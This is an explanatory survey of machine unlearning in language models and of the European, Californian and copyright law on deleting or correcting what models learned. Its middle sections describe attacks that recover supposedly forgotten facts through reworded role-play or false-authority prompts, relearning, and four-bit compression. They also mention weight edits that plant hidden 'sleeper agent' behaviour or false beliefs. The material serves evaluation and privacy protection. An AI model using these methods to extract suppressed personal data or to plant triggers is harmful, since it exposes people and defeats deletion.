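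A score near 0.5 can also be misleading, because a ruined model predicts every text badly. Gulati and Wunder therefore set two further conditions. First, the loss on the deleted records must change at least half as much as it does under retraining, while the loss on the retained records changes little. Second, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) may rise by at most 10%. In the one setting where the membership test was valid, they tried SCRUB and versions of gradient ascent and NPO that also trained on the retain set, and no configuration met all the conditions. These results cover only records added in finetuning, where retraining a model as a control is feasible.

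Even a good test gives mostly false alarms when deleted records are rare. If a share π of the records are deleted ones, and the test flags a fraction t of those and a fraction f of the others, the share of flags that are right is:

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Suppose there is one deleted record for every 100 others. If a test catches 80% of the deleted records and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, about 7% of the records it flags will be deleted ones. The test would be little use to someone searching the whole set for deleted records, but a novelist who already suspects that the company used his chapter starts from better odds.

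### Comparing the model before and after

Attacks are much easier with both the original and unlearned versions of a model, as Neel and colleagues warned. According to *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025), existing membership attacks did slightly better on unlearned models than on the originals, and an attack that used both did much better. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) found the same advantage with GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion weights. Many of the retained records also became easier to identify after unlearning, so one person's deletion request can expose someone else.

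Even thorough erasure can reveal which records were forgotten. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes an attack that sorts records into forgotten, retained and never used. On one set of texts, its F1 score for the forgotten records (a combined measure of missed records and false alarms) was 71% against a small language model retrained from scratch and 56% against one altered by gradient ascent. A retrained model responds to forgotten records as it does to any others it was not trained on, so the attack presumably relied on differences between the retrained model and the original.

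*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) observes that a difference between the old and new models large enough to prove a deletion is also large enough to reveal which record the company deleted. Stock refusals and sudden jumps in perplexity can reveal the record even to someone who sees only the new model. The woman would not want a stranger to compare the two models, but an auditor bound to secrecy could do so safely.

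### Asking the question another way

A stalker doesn't care whether the company used the page. He wants the address, and he can keep rewording his question.

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), a study from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues tested how well unlearning withstands this. The eight researchers also presented the study on Microsoft Research's blog as *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026). They taught Llama-3.2-3B about the 200 made-up authors in TOFU, then tried six ways of making it forget some of them.

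Two of the six methods left the weights unchanged and worked only through the prompt. They did poorly on standard tests, and worse as the number of authors to forget grew. Such methods also offer no protection once the weights are public. As *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, anyone who runs the model without the added prompt gets the original model.

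The other four methods changed the weights: NPO; SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO; AltPO, which also teaches plausible alternative answers; and RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activity on the forgotten material. A second language model attacked the resulting models in eight styles, such as role-play and false claims of authority, and reworked its questions when they failed. The attacks covered 40 questions about two forgotten authors. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the true answer it revealed, and a score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

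| Method | Forget quality (0 to 1) | Average attack success (%) | Least successful style (%) | Most successful style (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 | 47.5 | 87.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 | 50.0 | 85.0 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 | 70.0 | 95.0 |

Without unlearning, attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time, so the best method lowered the rate by less than 15 percentage points. Yet SimNPO had nearly perfect forget quality, which measures how closely the model's behaviour on the forgotten questions resembles a retrained model's. In TOFU, forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test, so a high value means only that the test found no clear difference, and with 40 questions it could easily miss one.

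The attack figures probably overstate the leak, though. One success Gupta and colleagues present is SimNPO's correct answer that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model never trained on him might guess from his name. The automatic judge was also lenient, giving 0.739 to an answer that this author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they are a florist and a game developer. A person who checked ten responses agreed with the judge on seven. A more useful baseline would be the success rate of the same attacks on a model retrained without the two authors. A rate of 20% would mean that unlearning had failed badly, while 60% would mean that most of the apparent leak came from guesses and lenient scoring.

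Some of the attacks certainly succeeded, since several responses repeated whole sentences about the authors' prose styles and themes, which nobody could guess. Even a fairly direct request for the facts worked about 80% of the time.

When Gupta and colleagues asked the questions in seven other languages, only 33 of 1,116 answers (2.95%) counted as leaks. This rate is not comparable with the figures above because the researchers did not try to trick the model, and they counted words shared with the reference answer instead of using the judge. If they did not translate the answers back into English before scoring them, a correct reply in Hindi would have scored close to zero.

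### Where the lost probability goes

These failures occur partly because the probability taken from a forbidden answer must go to other answers, and often goes to a paraphrase of it. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this the squeezing effect.

In one example, the model had learned that the made-up author Hsiao Yun-Hwa "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". NPO cut the probability of that sentence from 0.98 to 0.06 and its word overlap with the model's answer from 1.00 to 0.20, but the model still answered, "She mainly writes in English." In another example, gradient ascent made the model repeat the word "always", which brought both measures to zero, the best possible score.

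To see whether the paraphrase was a fluke, Li and colleagues sampled many answers from the original model and sorted them by probability. The most likely answers were also the closest in meaning to the ones the model was supposed to forget. During NPO, these answers became more likely and stayed that way. Under gradient ascent, they became more likely at first, and then the whole model degraded.

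Triantafillou and colleagues question whether this is a failure of NPO. It may not be if the developer wanted to remove one exact sentence, though they read Li and colleagues as wanting to remove the concept. But Li and colleagues also compared NPO with retraining, and NPO's answers stayed considerably closer in meaning to the forgotten ones than the retrained model's answers did. A model retrained without the facts about Hsiao would have no particular basis for naming the language she writes in. So NPO also fell short of record erasure, at least in this experiment.

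Their remedy is to lower the probability of the model's own most confident answers along with that of the target. The paper's title calls these answers "beliefs". The gain over NPO was modest. On a test with 1% of TOFU to forget and a model with 8 billion weights, their better version scored 0.37 on forgetting, compared with 0.31 for NPO and 0.53 for retraining.

The remedy of also suppressing the model's second most likely answer could backfire when the goal is to correct a belief. NPO probably restored the truth in *RESTOR* because the truth was the second most likely answer, and the remedy might suppress it too. The remedy makes sense for the woman's address, because the second most likely answer there is likely to be the same address worded differently.

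### Bringing knowledge back with further training

Someone who has the weights can try relearning, which means training the model a little more and seeing what returns. The test needs careful design, because an attacker who trains on the woman's address will get it back even if unlearning had removed it.

In 2024 Deeb and Roger devised a way to tell whether an attack recovers old facts or teaches them again. They let an attacker retrain the model on some of the facts it had supposedly lost, then tested it on others that nobody could work out from the first group. If the second group came back too, the retraining could not have taught it, so those facts must still have been in the weights. Accuracy on the held-back facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, according to *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese technology news report on newer work. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations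 (CIR)* (2025) calls the result definitive proof that the unlearning methods had not removed the facts.

The reason so little training can restore unlearned material is fairly well understood. The LessWrong post *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* explains that unlearning tends to cut the link between a question and its answer while leaving the underlying structure in place. Further training restores that link, which takes much less change than learning the material from scratch.

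However, recovery is not always a sign of hidden knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested relearning on four unlearned models and found that, on three of them, the methods that looked best beforehand showed the most recovery. But when gradient ascent had badly damaged one of the models, Zephyr-7B, relearning raised its accuracy on the forgotten subject by about 17 percentage points and its general accuracy from 26% to 55%. Measuring both accuracies shows that the attack partly repaired the model, so some of the gain on the forgotten subject may have come from its being able to answer questions again.

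An Anthropic study from November 2026, covered by 新智元, looked for hidden knowledge inside 23 models that had undergone unlearning of knowledge useful for cyberattacks. Some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. But when the researchers compared the probabilities that the models gave to the full text of each option, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. In a few models, resetting dozens of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their old state brought suppressed answers back to first place. Some unlearning methods seemed to scramble the model's calculations whenever it processed text about cybersecurity, while others, including NPO, let it compute the answer and blocked it near the output.

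### Recovery by compression

People sometimes undo the change without bad intentions. They often compress a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and this can bring back text the model had supposedly forgotten.

The usual method is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. *QUAIL* (2026) explains the danger with the spacing between the values that remain available:

Δ = (w_max − w_min) / 2^N

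Here w_max and w_min are the largest and smallest weights and N is the number of bits. If weights run from −0.5 to 0.5, the spacing is 0.0625 with four bits and about 0.004 with eight. If unlearning moved each weight by 0.001, about a quarter of the weights would round to a different value with eight bits, but only 1.6% would with four. The four-bit model would then have nearly the same weights as it would without unlearning. In tests of seven methods on TOFU, *DurableUn* (2026) found no recovery at eight bits and substantial recovery at four.

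*BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) points out that this explanation is incomplete. The 1.6% of weights that do change each move by a full step of 0.0625, which averages to 0.001 across all the weights. With millions of weights, the small change should therefore survive on average.

They trace much of the trouble to two widely used unlearning programs, which store weights in a 16-bit format and round them to the nearest available value after every training step. The available values are farther apart for large weights, so small updates to those weights are lost in rounding, and between 83% and 95% of all weights never changed. The changes were concentrated in weights close to zero, which some four-bit formats round back to their starting values.

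Yuan and Yuan then changed only the rounding, so that each weight is rounded up or down at random, with the closer value proportionally more likely. On Llama-2-7B and a set of news articles, this cut the score for word-for-word recall after one kind of four-bit compression from 30.2 to 0.09, but that model had forgotten more than it should have. When they stopped training earlier, compression raised recall by about 25 points with ordinary rounding and about 2 with random rounding. One coarse form of compression still caused some leakage, but much of the fragility in earlier results may be due to a software fault rather than a property of unlearning.

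A retrained reference model also helps in interpreting compression tests. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) compressed unlearned models to four bits on MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and books. The compressed retrained model scored 20.06 on one measure of remaining knowledge, so NPO's rise from 0 to 14.61 does not indicate a leak. A variant of NPO rose from 6.32 to 39.35, well above the retrained model's score, which shows a real recovery of knowledge. The removal achieved by *KUDA* (2026) survived compression to eight and four bits, with some loss of general usefulness at four.

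### Why membership inference is the wrong test for a concept

Relearning and compression can test concept removal as well as record erasure. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that membership inference, which tests only whether particular examples were in the training data, cannot test concept removal.

Suppose the company runs an unlearning method on the 100 vitamin articles it has found, and a membership test can no longer detect that they were in the training data. The model may still retain the whole claim from the other 900 articles. Triantafillou and colleagues note that a membership test on those other articles might succeed, which would show that the concept was still in the model.

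When there are 1,000 similar articles and each hardly affects the model, an attacker might do no better than chance even before any unlearning. The test can also fail a model that has unlearned successfully. If unlearning makes the model assign the 100 articles abnormally low probability, an attacker can tell that they were treated differently, but this doesn't matter when the goal is to remove a dangerous skill.

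*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) adapts the test to this problem. It compares the claims a method targeted with related claims it did not target, and with unrelated claims from outside the training data. If the related claims still look like training data after unlearning, the forgetting has not spread to them. This is closer to the test that concept removal requires, but it still measures how familiar a claim is to the model rather than what the model can do with it.

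### Attacks on a corrected belief

The vitamin claim does not need to be kept secret, so the danger is that the model will start acting on it again. Researchers have tested some of the ways this could happen much more than others.

One way to attack a correction is to argue for the old belief. The closest evidence on this comes from the debate tests of Slocum and colleagues, in which models mostly held on to claims implanted with synthetic documents. Those claims were false, so the tests show that the method can produce beliefs that withstand argument, but not that a corrected model would resist a patient who insists that the vitamin worked for his cousin. The model also shouldn't resist all arguments, because it should change its mind if a good new trial finds that the vitamin does help.

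**Relapse under further training.** Jose and Stastny found that an old association could still steer a model's later learning after synthetic documents had seemed to change its view. The relearning results similarly show how easily a little training can reconnect old knowledge. But the relearning attackers were trying to recover facts, so their results don't show how often ordinary training, such as a company finetuning its corrected model on customer service chats, brings back an old mistake.

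**Renewed poisoning.** The seller can publish another 1,000 articles and wait for the company to collect new training data. Record erasure has a similar weakness if someone reposts the woman's address, but the company can search for an address more easily than for a vitamin claim that can be worded in many different ways. Goel, Pawelczyk, Rezaei and their colleagues did not poison their repaired models again, so their experiments don't show whether a correction makes the next attack harder. It might if the model has learned why the earlier articles were wrong, but there is little reason to expect any resistance if it has learned only to give a different answer.

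Inconsistency between contexts is the threat with the most evidence. *OFFSIDE* and the editing studies found corrections that held in some contexts and not in others. Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that wording matters a lot, since some styles of question succeeded far more often than others. An attacker who knows about such gaps could look for a context in which the old belief survives.

**Misuse of the power to correct.** The tools that implant a truth can also implant a falsehood with few resources, as Slocum and colleagues showed. Whoever controls the weights could make a model falsely believe that a competitor's drug is dangerous. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*, reports the related risk that small edits to the weights could plant a hidden behaviour. That technique plants triggered behaviour rather than beliefs,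 and Microsoft had not seen anyone use it outside research. Erasure can also be abused, for example to remove true reports of a scandal, but it does not usually let the abuser choose what the model says instead.

Compression could also undo a correction if the correction consists of small changes to many weights. The experiments described above measured whether forgotten text returned, not whether a corrected belief lasted. The company could easily check this by compressing the model and asking the patient's questions again.

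### When a corrected model repeats the old falsehood

Rephrased questions, further training and compression are useful tests for all three goals, but the same answer can fail one goal and meet another. Suppose a tester asks about the vitamin and the model replies that many articles once claimed it cured the disease, but later trials found no benefit. Gupta and colleagues' judge scores an answer by how much of the forgotten material it reveals, so it might well count this as a leak. That would be fair for concept removal, because a model that had never trained on the articles would probably not know what they claimed. For the patient, though, it is a very good answer.

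Three questions help to tell the cases apart. The table shows what one would expect of three models.

| Question | Concept removed | Claim merely suppressed | Belief corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the articles claim? | It does not know | It declines, but may tell someone who rewords the question | That the vitamin cures the disease |
| Is that true? | It guesses from general medical knowledge | It declines or gives a trained denial | No, and it can explain why |
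| Plan my treatment | The plan depends on the guess | The plan may leave out the prescribed drug | The plan includes the drug |

The first question is the one used in an extraction test. It can't distinguish a corrected belief from an untouched one on its own, because both models know what the articles said. The treatment plan is a better test because the request never mentions the articles, so the model can't pass by recognizing the topic and reciting a disclaimer. A tester should also let the model speak in character. If asked for a scene with a vitamin salesman, a corrected model can write a convincing sales pitch. It has relapsed only if the pitch affects its advice after the scene ends.

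It is harder to say whether keeping the falsehood in the model makes relapse more likely. The old claim is still in the weights, and the relearning experiments suggest that a little training might turn "people once believed this" back into "this is true". But a model that retains both the claim and the case against it may identify the seller's next articles as false, while a model without the claim would have no basis for rejecting them. A direct test would correct one copy of a model, remove the claim from another, train both on the same new false articles, and count how many articles it takes before each copy starts leaving out the drug.

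## What the law on deletion asks of a trained model

When the woman or the novelist demands deletion, the company can delete the page from its stored training data, change the model's weights, or stop the chatbot from showing the text to users. Bogen and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, stress that success at one of these does not guarantee success at another. A company can wipe the page from its files while the finished model still recites the address, or block the address in every answer while the page stays in its files and its effect stays in the weights.

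Most of the laws people invoke here are older than chatbots and don't specify which of the three they require. Regulators and courts have begun to decide, and their answers differ.

### The right to erasure

Article 17 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, better known as the GDPR, entitles a person to have an organisation erase personal data about her "without undue delay". She needs one of six grounds:

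- the organisation no longer needs the data;
- she withdraws her consent, and there is no other legal basis for using the data;
- she objects, and the organisation has no overriding reason to continue;
- the organisation processed the data unlawfully;
- another law requires erasure;
- the organisation collected the data by offering an online service to a child.

A company that scraped the woman's address from the web never had her consent, so she has none to withdraw. She would probably object to the company's use of her address, or argue that the scraping was unlawful. It is hard to think of an overriding reason for a chatbot to be able to provide one private person's address.

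The right does not apply where an organisation needs the data for freedom of expression, a legal duty or public task, public health, archiving and research, or legal claims. Cost and technical difficulty count only under a separate duty, which requires an organisation that has made data public to take reasonable steps to tell others about the request, given the available technology and the cost. The company therefore can't refuse the woman simply because retraining is expensive.

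But Article 17 covers "personal data" and doesn't mention models. It clearly applies to the page in the company's files, but it applies to the weights only if they contain personal data about her. Bogen and colleagues note that machine learning researchers commonly assume it applies to trained models, and that the question is still unsettled. European authorities chose the right to erasure as their joint enforcement topic for 2025, according to CMS's *The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) makes the right to erasure*.

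### When a model contains personal data

The main guidance is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep the GDPR applied consistently across Europe. Ireland's data protection authority had asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous, in which case the GDPR would not apply to the model.

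The board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, because the data may remain "absorbed" in the weights in a mathematical form from which someone can recover it. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that someone could extract their personal data from the model itself or obtain it by asking the model questions, even by accident. Authorities have to consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data. Which means are reasonably likely depends on the cost and time involved, the available technology, and how the company has released the model.

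A chatbot that gives the woman's address 90% of the time when someone types her name plainly fails. Refusal training would help less than it appears to. Gupta and colleagues showed how often a second language model can extract supposedly forgotten facts, and an attack that needs only a chatbot and some time may well count as a reasonably likely means. The board also wants authorities to consider direct access to the model, so a company that publishes its weights has to worry about relearning too.

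This test differs from the standard for record erasure, which compares the model with one retrained without the record. Suppose the company retrains without the page, but two other pages together reveal where the woman lives. The new model meets the standard for record erasure but may still contain personal data about her. The legal question is what people can find out about her from the model, regardless of which pages the information came from.

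The opinion gives unlearning a modest role. Companies often train models without consent by relying on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that requires them to weigh their own purposes against the interests of the people concerned. The board lists extra measures that can count in a company's favor. A company can let people report that a model has memorized their data, along with the prompts that reveal it, so that the company can reproduce the problem and try unlearning techniques. It can also filter outputs or train the model further to try to remove or suppress personal data. The board distinguishes these measures from what the GDPR already requires, so a company can't conclude from the opinion that running an unlearning method satisfies an erasure request.

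If a company trained its model unlawfully, an authority can fine it or order it to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, the authority can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. The order has to be proportionate. Authorities may consider the risk to people, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data, whether a remedy is technically and financially feasible, and whether the company could retrain. Cost can therefore affect the order, although Article 17 doesn't list it as an exception. An order to destroy a large model over one address would be hard to defend, but it would be easier to defend if the model was built mostly from stolen medical records.

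### The contrary view from Hamburg

Five months before the board's opinion, a German regional authority reached the opposite conclusion. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, argues that language models store no personal data.

The paper gives the example of the name Mia Müller, which a model receives as the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model learns that "Mü" is often followed by "ller" in some contexts and by "he" in others, as in *Mühe*, the German for "effort". The EU's highest court has treated vehicle identification numbers and IP addresses as personal data because they serve to identify a particular person or a person's property. The paper argues that tokens and the statistical relations between them do not serve that function. It adds that extracting training data takes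 expertise and money, that confirming the result requires access to the training data, and that some attacks may be illegal, so they fall outside the means the law takes into account.

On this view, the woman can demand erasure from the chatbot's inputs and outputs but not from the model, and a business may lawfully use a model that someone else trained unlawfully. The paper cites the Danish authority, which had likewise concluded in 2023 that a model itself contains no personal data.

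The paper is right that a plausible answer doesn't prove storage, since a model can guess. Its argument from tokens is much weaker, because a telephone directory also consists of characters that mean nothing individually, yet their arrangement gives people's numbers. If training on one page raises the probability of the correct address from 5% to 90%, the weights hold information about that woman in any ordinary sense. No attack is necessary when the chatbot gives the address in reply to a plain question.

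Others in Germany and in academia have disagreed with Hamburg. Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), states that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. Nolte, Finck and Meding argue in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) that a model that has memorized personal data remains subject to the GDPR after training. The EDPB's approach seems sounder because it depends on what a particular model reveals, though it leaves companies less certain of their legal obligations.

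The table shows what would follow for the woman if she has a valid ground for erasure.

| What the company does | If the weights hold her address | If no language model stores personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the page from its files | Incomplete, since the address is still in the model | Deals with the files, but she can still complain about answers that reveal the address |
| Filters the address out of answers | Incomplete, for the same reason | Deals with the answers for as long as the filter works |
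| Retrains without the page | Complete, if nothing else in the data reveals the address | More than she can demand |

The Hamburg position would treat chatbots rather like search engines. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that Google had to hide certain links from people searching in the EU. Bogen and colleagues note that the court did not necessarily require Google to delete the information from its storage. That arrangement works because Google controls what its users see, which a company cannot do if it lets people download its model.

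### A proposed fallback for sensitive data

The GDPR may soon distinguish between removing data from a model and suppressing it. The European Commission's proposed package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, includes a rule on especially sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. CED (2026), a document from the Council of European Dentists, reproduces the wording. An organisation that finds such data in a training set or a model would have to remove it. If removal took "disproportionate effort", the organisation would instead have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and prevent other people from obtaining it.

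The Commission's explanation, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, gives the example of memorized data that a developer could remove only by re-engineering the model. The proposal therefore accepts suppressing data when removing it is too hard. It also assumes that a model can hold memorized personal data, contrary to the Hamburg paper.

A home address isn't normally sensitive data, so the rule would not cover the woman's page unless it revealed something like a stay in a psychiatric clinic. But it would be strange to make a company retrain a model to remove an address while letting it suppress a medical diagnosis instead. If the rule passes, companies will surely argue that the same fallback should apply to ordinary data.

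None of this is law yet. The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they want to keep the current definition of personal data. The argument about weights would therefore continue. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the governments' text would also confirm that developers may train AI on personal data under legitimate interest, without consent. People in the woman's position would then depend on their right to object. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027.

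### California's deletion right

California's Consumer Privacy Act gives a business 45 days to answer a deletion request and lets it extend that to 90 days. These deadlines suit databases better than models, and Bogen and colleagues see them as one reason for the interest in faster unlearning methods.

California has gone further than the EU by naming AI in its definition of personal information. Under AB 1008, an amendment in force since January 2025, personal information can exist in several formats, including AI systems capable of outputting it. Because the definition depends on what a system can output, a company might argue that a chatbot with a reliable filter no longer qualifies, even if a person's address is still in the weights. That argument would be harder to make about a downloadable model.

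The woman may have no claim in California. The deletion right there covers information that a business collected from the person herself, and her address came from somebody else's web page. The law also exempts much publicly available information. A user would have a better case if she had typed her own address into the chatbot and the company had then used her conversations for training.

### Whether a memorized text is a copy

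The novelist's chapter is not personal data about him, so he has to rely on copyright. Copyright restricts copying, which again raises the question of what the weights contain. In November 2025 a German court and an English court gave answers that look contradictory.

The German case concerned song lyrics by nine well-known authors. GEMA, which collects royalties for German musicians and songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies because ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics in response to simple requests. On 11 November the Regional Court in Munich ruled largely in GEMA's favour. It held that the models contained the lyrics in reproducible form and that this was itself a reproduction under copyright law, separate from the one made when the chatbot prints them. The court relied partly on the probabilities of the memorized tokens, which were "often close to 100%", according to an article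 on Mondaq.

OpenAI had invoked an exception for copying works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court applied this exception to preparing training data but not to training the model, because lyrics that stay in the weights no longer serve any analysis. For a novelist with a similar case, the company's file of the chapter might be lawful even if the model trained on it was not.

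The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. It also granted GEMA's claims for information and damages, as Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports. The court rejected GEMA's complaint that ChatGPT had attributed altered lyrics to the authors. OpenAI has appealed.

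A filter on the chatbot's answers would not satisfy such an order, because the copy would remain in the weights. But the novelist could accept a weaker kind of removal than the woman could. Li and colleagues found that NPO can leave a model paraphrasing a text it no longer recites. That would be useless for hiding an address. Copyright, however, protects the way a work is expressed and not its facts or ideas, so a model that can summarize the chapter but no longer recite it may have stopped infringing. A close imitation could still be similar enough to infringe.

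In the English case, Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, according to Tobitt (2025). That left a claim of secondary infringement, which covers people who import or distribute an "infringing copy" that someone else made. According to another piece on Mondaq, the High Court accepted that an intangible thing such as a model can be an "article" under this rule. But it held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it was not a copy.

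The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, as Sookman (2025) explains, Getty argued that it only had to show that making the weights in the UK would have infringed copyright. It did not try to prove that the weights contained its photographs, and according to Adde (2026), the evidence was that they had never stored any copies. The Munich court had evidence that the model recited the works in question. An English court with similar evidence could follow the reasoning in Getty and still find that the model contained a copy.

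Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty obtained permission to appeal in December 2025 and took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026. Even a victory might achieve little, because Stability distributes its weights in the UK only for the downloadable version of the model, as Taylor Wessing (2026) points out. People who use the web version send their requests to servers abroad, so that version would presumably not infringe under this rule. The novelist might then have a claim over weights that someone in Leeds had downloaded, but not over the same weights on a server abroad.

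On 31 July 2026 the Munich court went further in a case against Suno, an American company whose AI generates music. The case covered six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 file, both of which discard some detail and still count as copies. The court found that Suno had infringed copyright by training the model in the United States, by keeping memorized songs in it, by offering it to the public, and through its outputs. The finding on training took 30 pages of analysis of fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. Suno lost partly because it had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions to obtain the songs.

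A ruling that is not yet final bars Suno from reproducing these songs or training on them without permission, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026). *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must also pay damages. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot reproduces news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. That opinion concerns outputs, so suppressing them may be an adequate remedy.

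### Destroying the files or the whole model

American cases have produced two more drastic remedies. In one, the developer destroys the training files but keeps the model. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action after a federal judge found that it had stored more than 7 million pirated books. The settlement also required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but not to delete or retrain any model. The judge had ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not.

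This is almost the reverse of the first Munich ruling, in which the court found that preparing the training data was lawful but that the memorized text in the model was not. If the company got the novelist's chapter from a pirate site, an American settlement of this kind could pay him and require the company to destroy the file. The model could still reproduce his chapter unless he also won a claim about its outputs.

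The other remedy is to destroy the model, which lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used it against several companies. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models built with users' photos. The FTC had accused the company of misleading users about facial recognition and of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy models built with data one of its apps had collected from children without their parents' permission.

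Deleting a model avoids the technical difficulties of unlearning, because nobody has to work out which weights a photo affected. It also removes derived capabilities, such as a general skill at recognizing faces, which a company could otherwise keep after deleting the photos. This makes sense when a model depends largely on data that the company should never have had. The case is very different for a large language model that learned from one address page and trillions of other words, and Bogen and colleagues call it extreme to delete a whole model at one person's request. The woman could not demand this from the FTC anyway, because the FTC uses its orders to punish a company's conduct, not to handle individual deletion requests.

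### Why one kind of deletion does not secure another

Even a company that retrains from scratch can't promise what its model will produce. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with permissive licences. Those pictures included people's own photographs of Mickey Mouse, taken at places like Disney World. When asked for Mickey Mouse, the model drew something that a court might well consider too similar to the original. Similarly, a model retrained without the novelist's chapter could still produce something too close to it if the training data included fans' retellings.

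Personal data can return in a similar way. A model might produce a deleted telephone number because it has learned what such numbers look like. Or a user might supply a few public facts about a man whose records the company has erased, and the model might infer his health from what it has learned from data about similar people. Bogen and colleagues observe that this may not matter if he objected only to the company using his records without consent, but it matters a great deal if he wanted to keep his illness private.

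Retraining also has limits as evidence in court. Suppose the novelist sues because the chatbot recited his chapter, and the company trains a second model without it. If the second model also recites the chapter, the company might argue that his text was not the cause, but the model may have learned it from other copies or long quotations. If the second model doesn't recite the chapter, the novelist's case looks stronger, but some of the difference may be chance, since training is partly random.

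Suppression has the opposite weakness, since it may require keeping the information someone wants deleted. A filter for Spiderman has to recognize Spiderman, so the system as a whole still needs information about him even if the developer has removed every trace from the model. Similarly, the woman might have to let the company keep her address on a list so that the chatbot never gives it to anyone else.

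## What the law asks when a model is wrong

The woman objects to the chatbot because it gives out her real address. Suppose it also falsely tells people that she has been to prison. She could still ask for deletion, but in Europe she could also demand that the company correct the statement, and she might sue for defamation. The patient who got bad advice about the vitamin is in a weaker position, because the false claim wasn't about him.

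### The duty to keep personal data accurate

Two articles of the GDPR deal with false data. Article 5(1)(d) requires an organisation to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify data that are inaccurate for the purpose it uses them for. This duty applies even if nobody complains. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them rectified and incomplete data completed, for instance by adding a statement of their own.

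Article 5 lets the organisation choose between erasing and rectifying. A company could therefore comply by removing the prison claim without replacing it, which is much closer to erasure than to belief correction. Article 16 goes further and requires the result to be accurate. The difference hardly matters in a database, but *RESTOR* found that removing a false answer from a model doesn't reliably bring back the true one.

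Because the law refers to purpose, a developer might argue that a chatbot exists to write plausible text, so a wrong guess is not inaccurate for that purpose. That defence is reasonable for a novel-writing tool but weak for a chatbot that answers questions about who somebody is.

### A wrong date of birth

The Austrian organisation noyb, which brings privacy cases across Europe, tested these rules in April 2024 by complaining to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of an unnamed public figure. The public figure was noyb's founder, Max Schrems, as he confirmed in Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024).

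ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date of birth for him instead of responding that it didn't have one. He asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the data. It could block answers to prompts that contained his name, but this would also block everything else about him. OpenAI also failed to tell him what data it held about him or where the data came from. noyb asked the authority to investigate, to order OpenAI to answer his access request and make its data processing comply with the law, and to fine the company.

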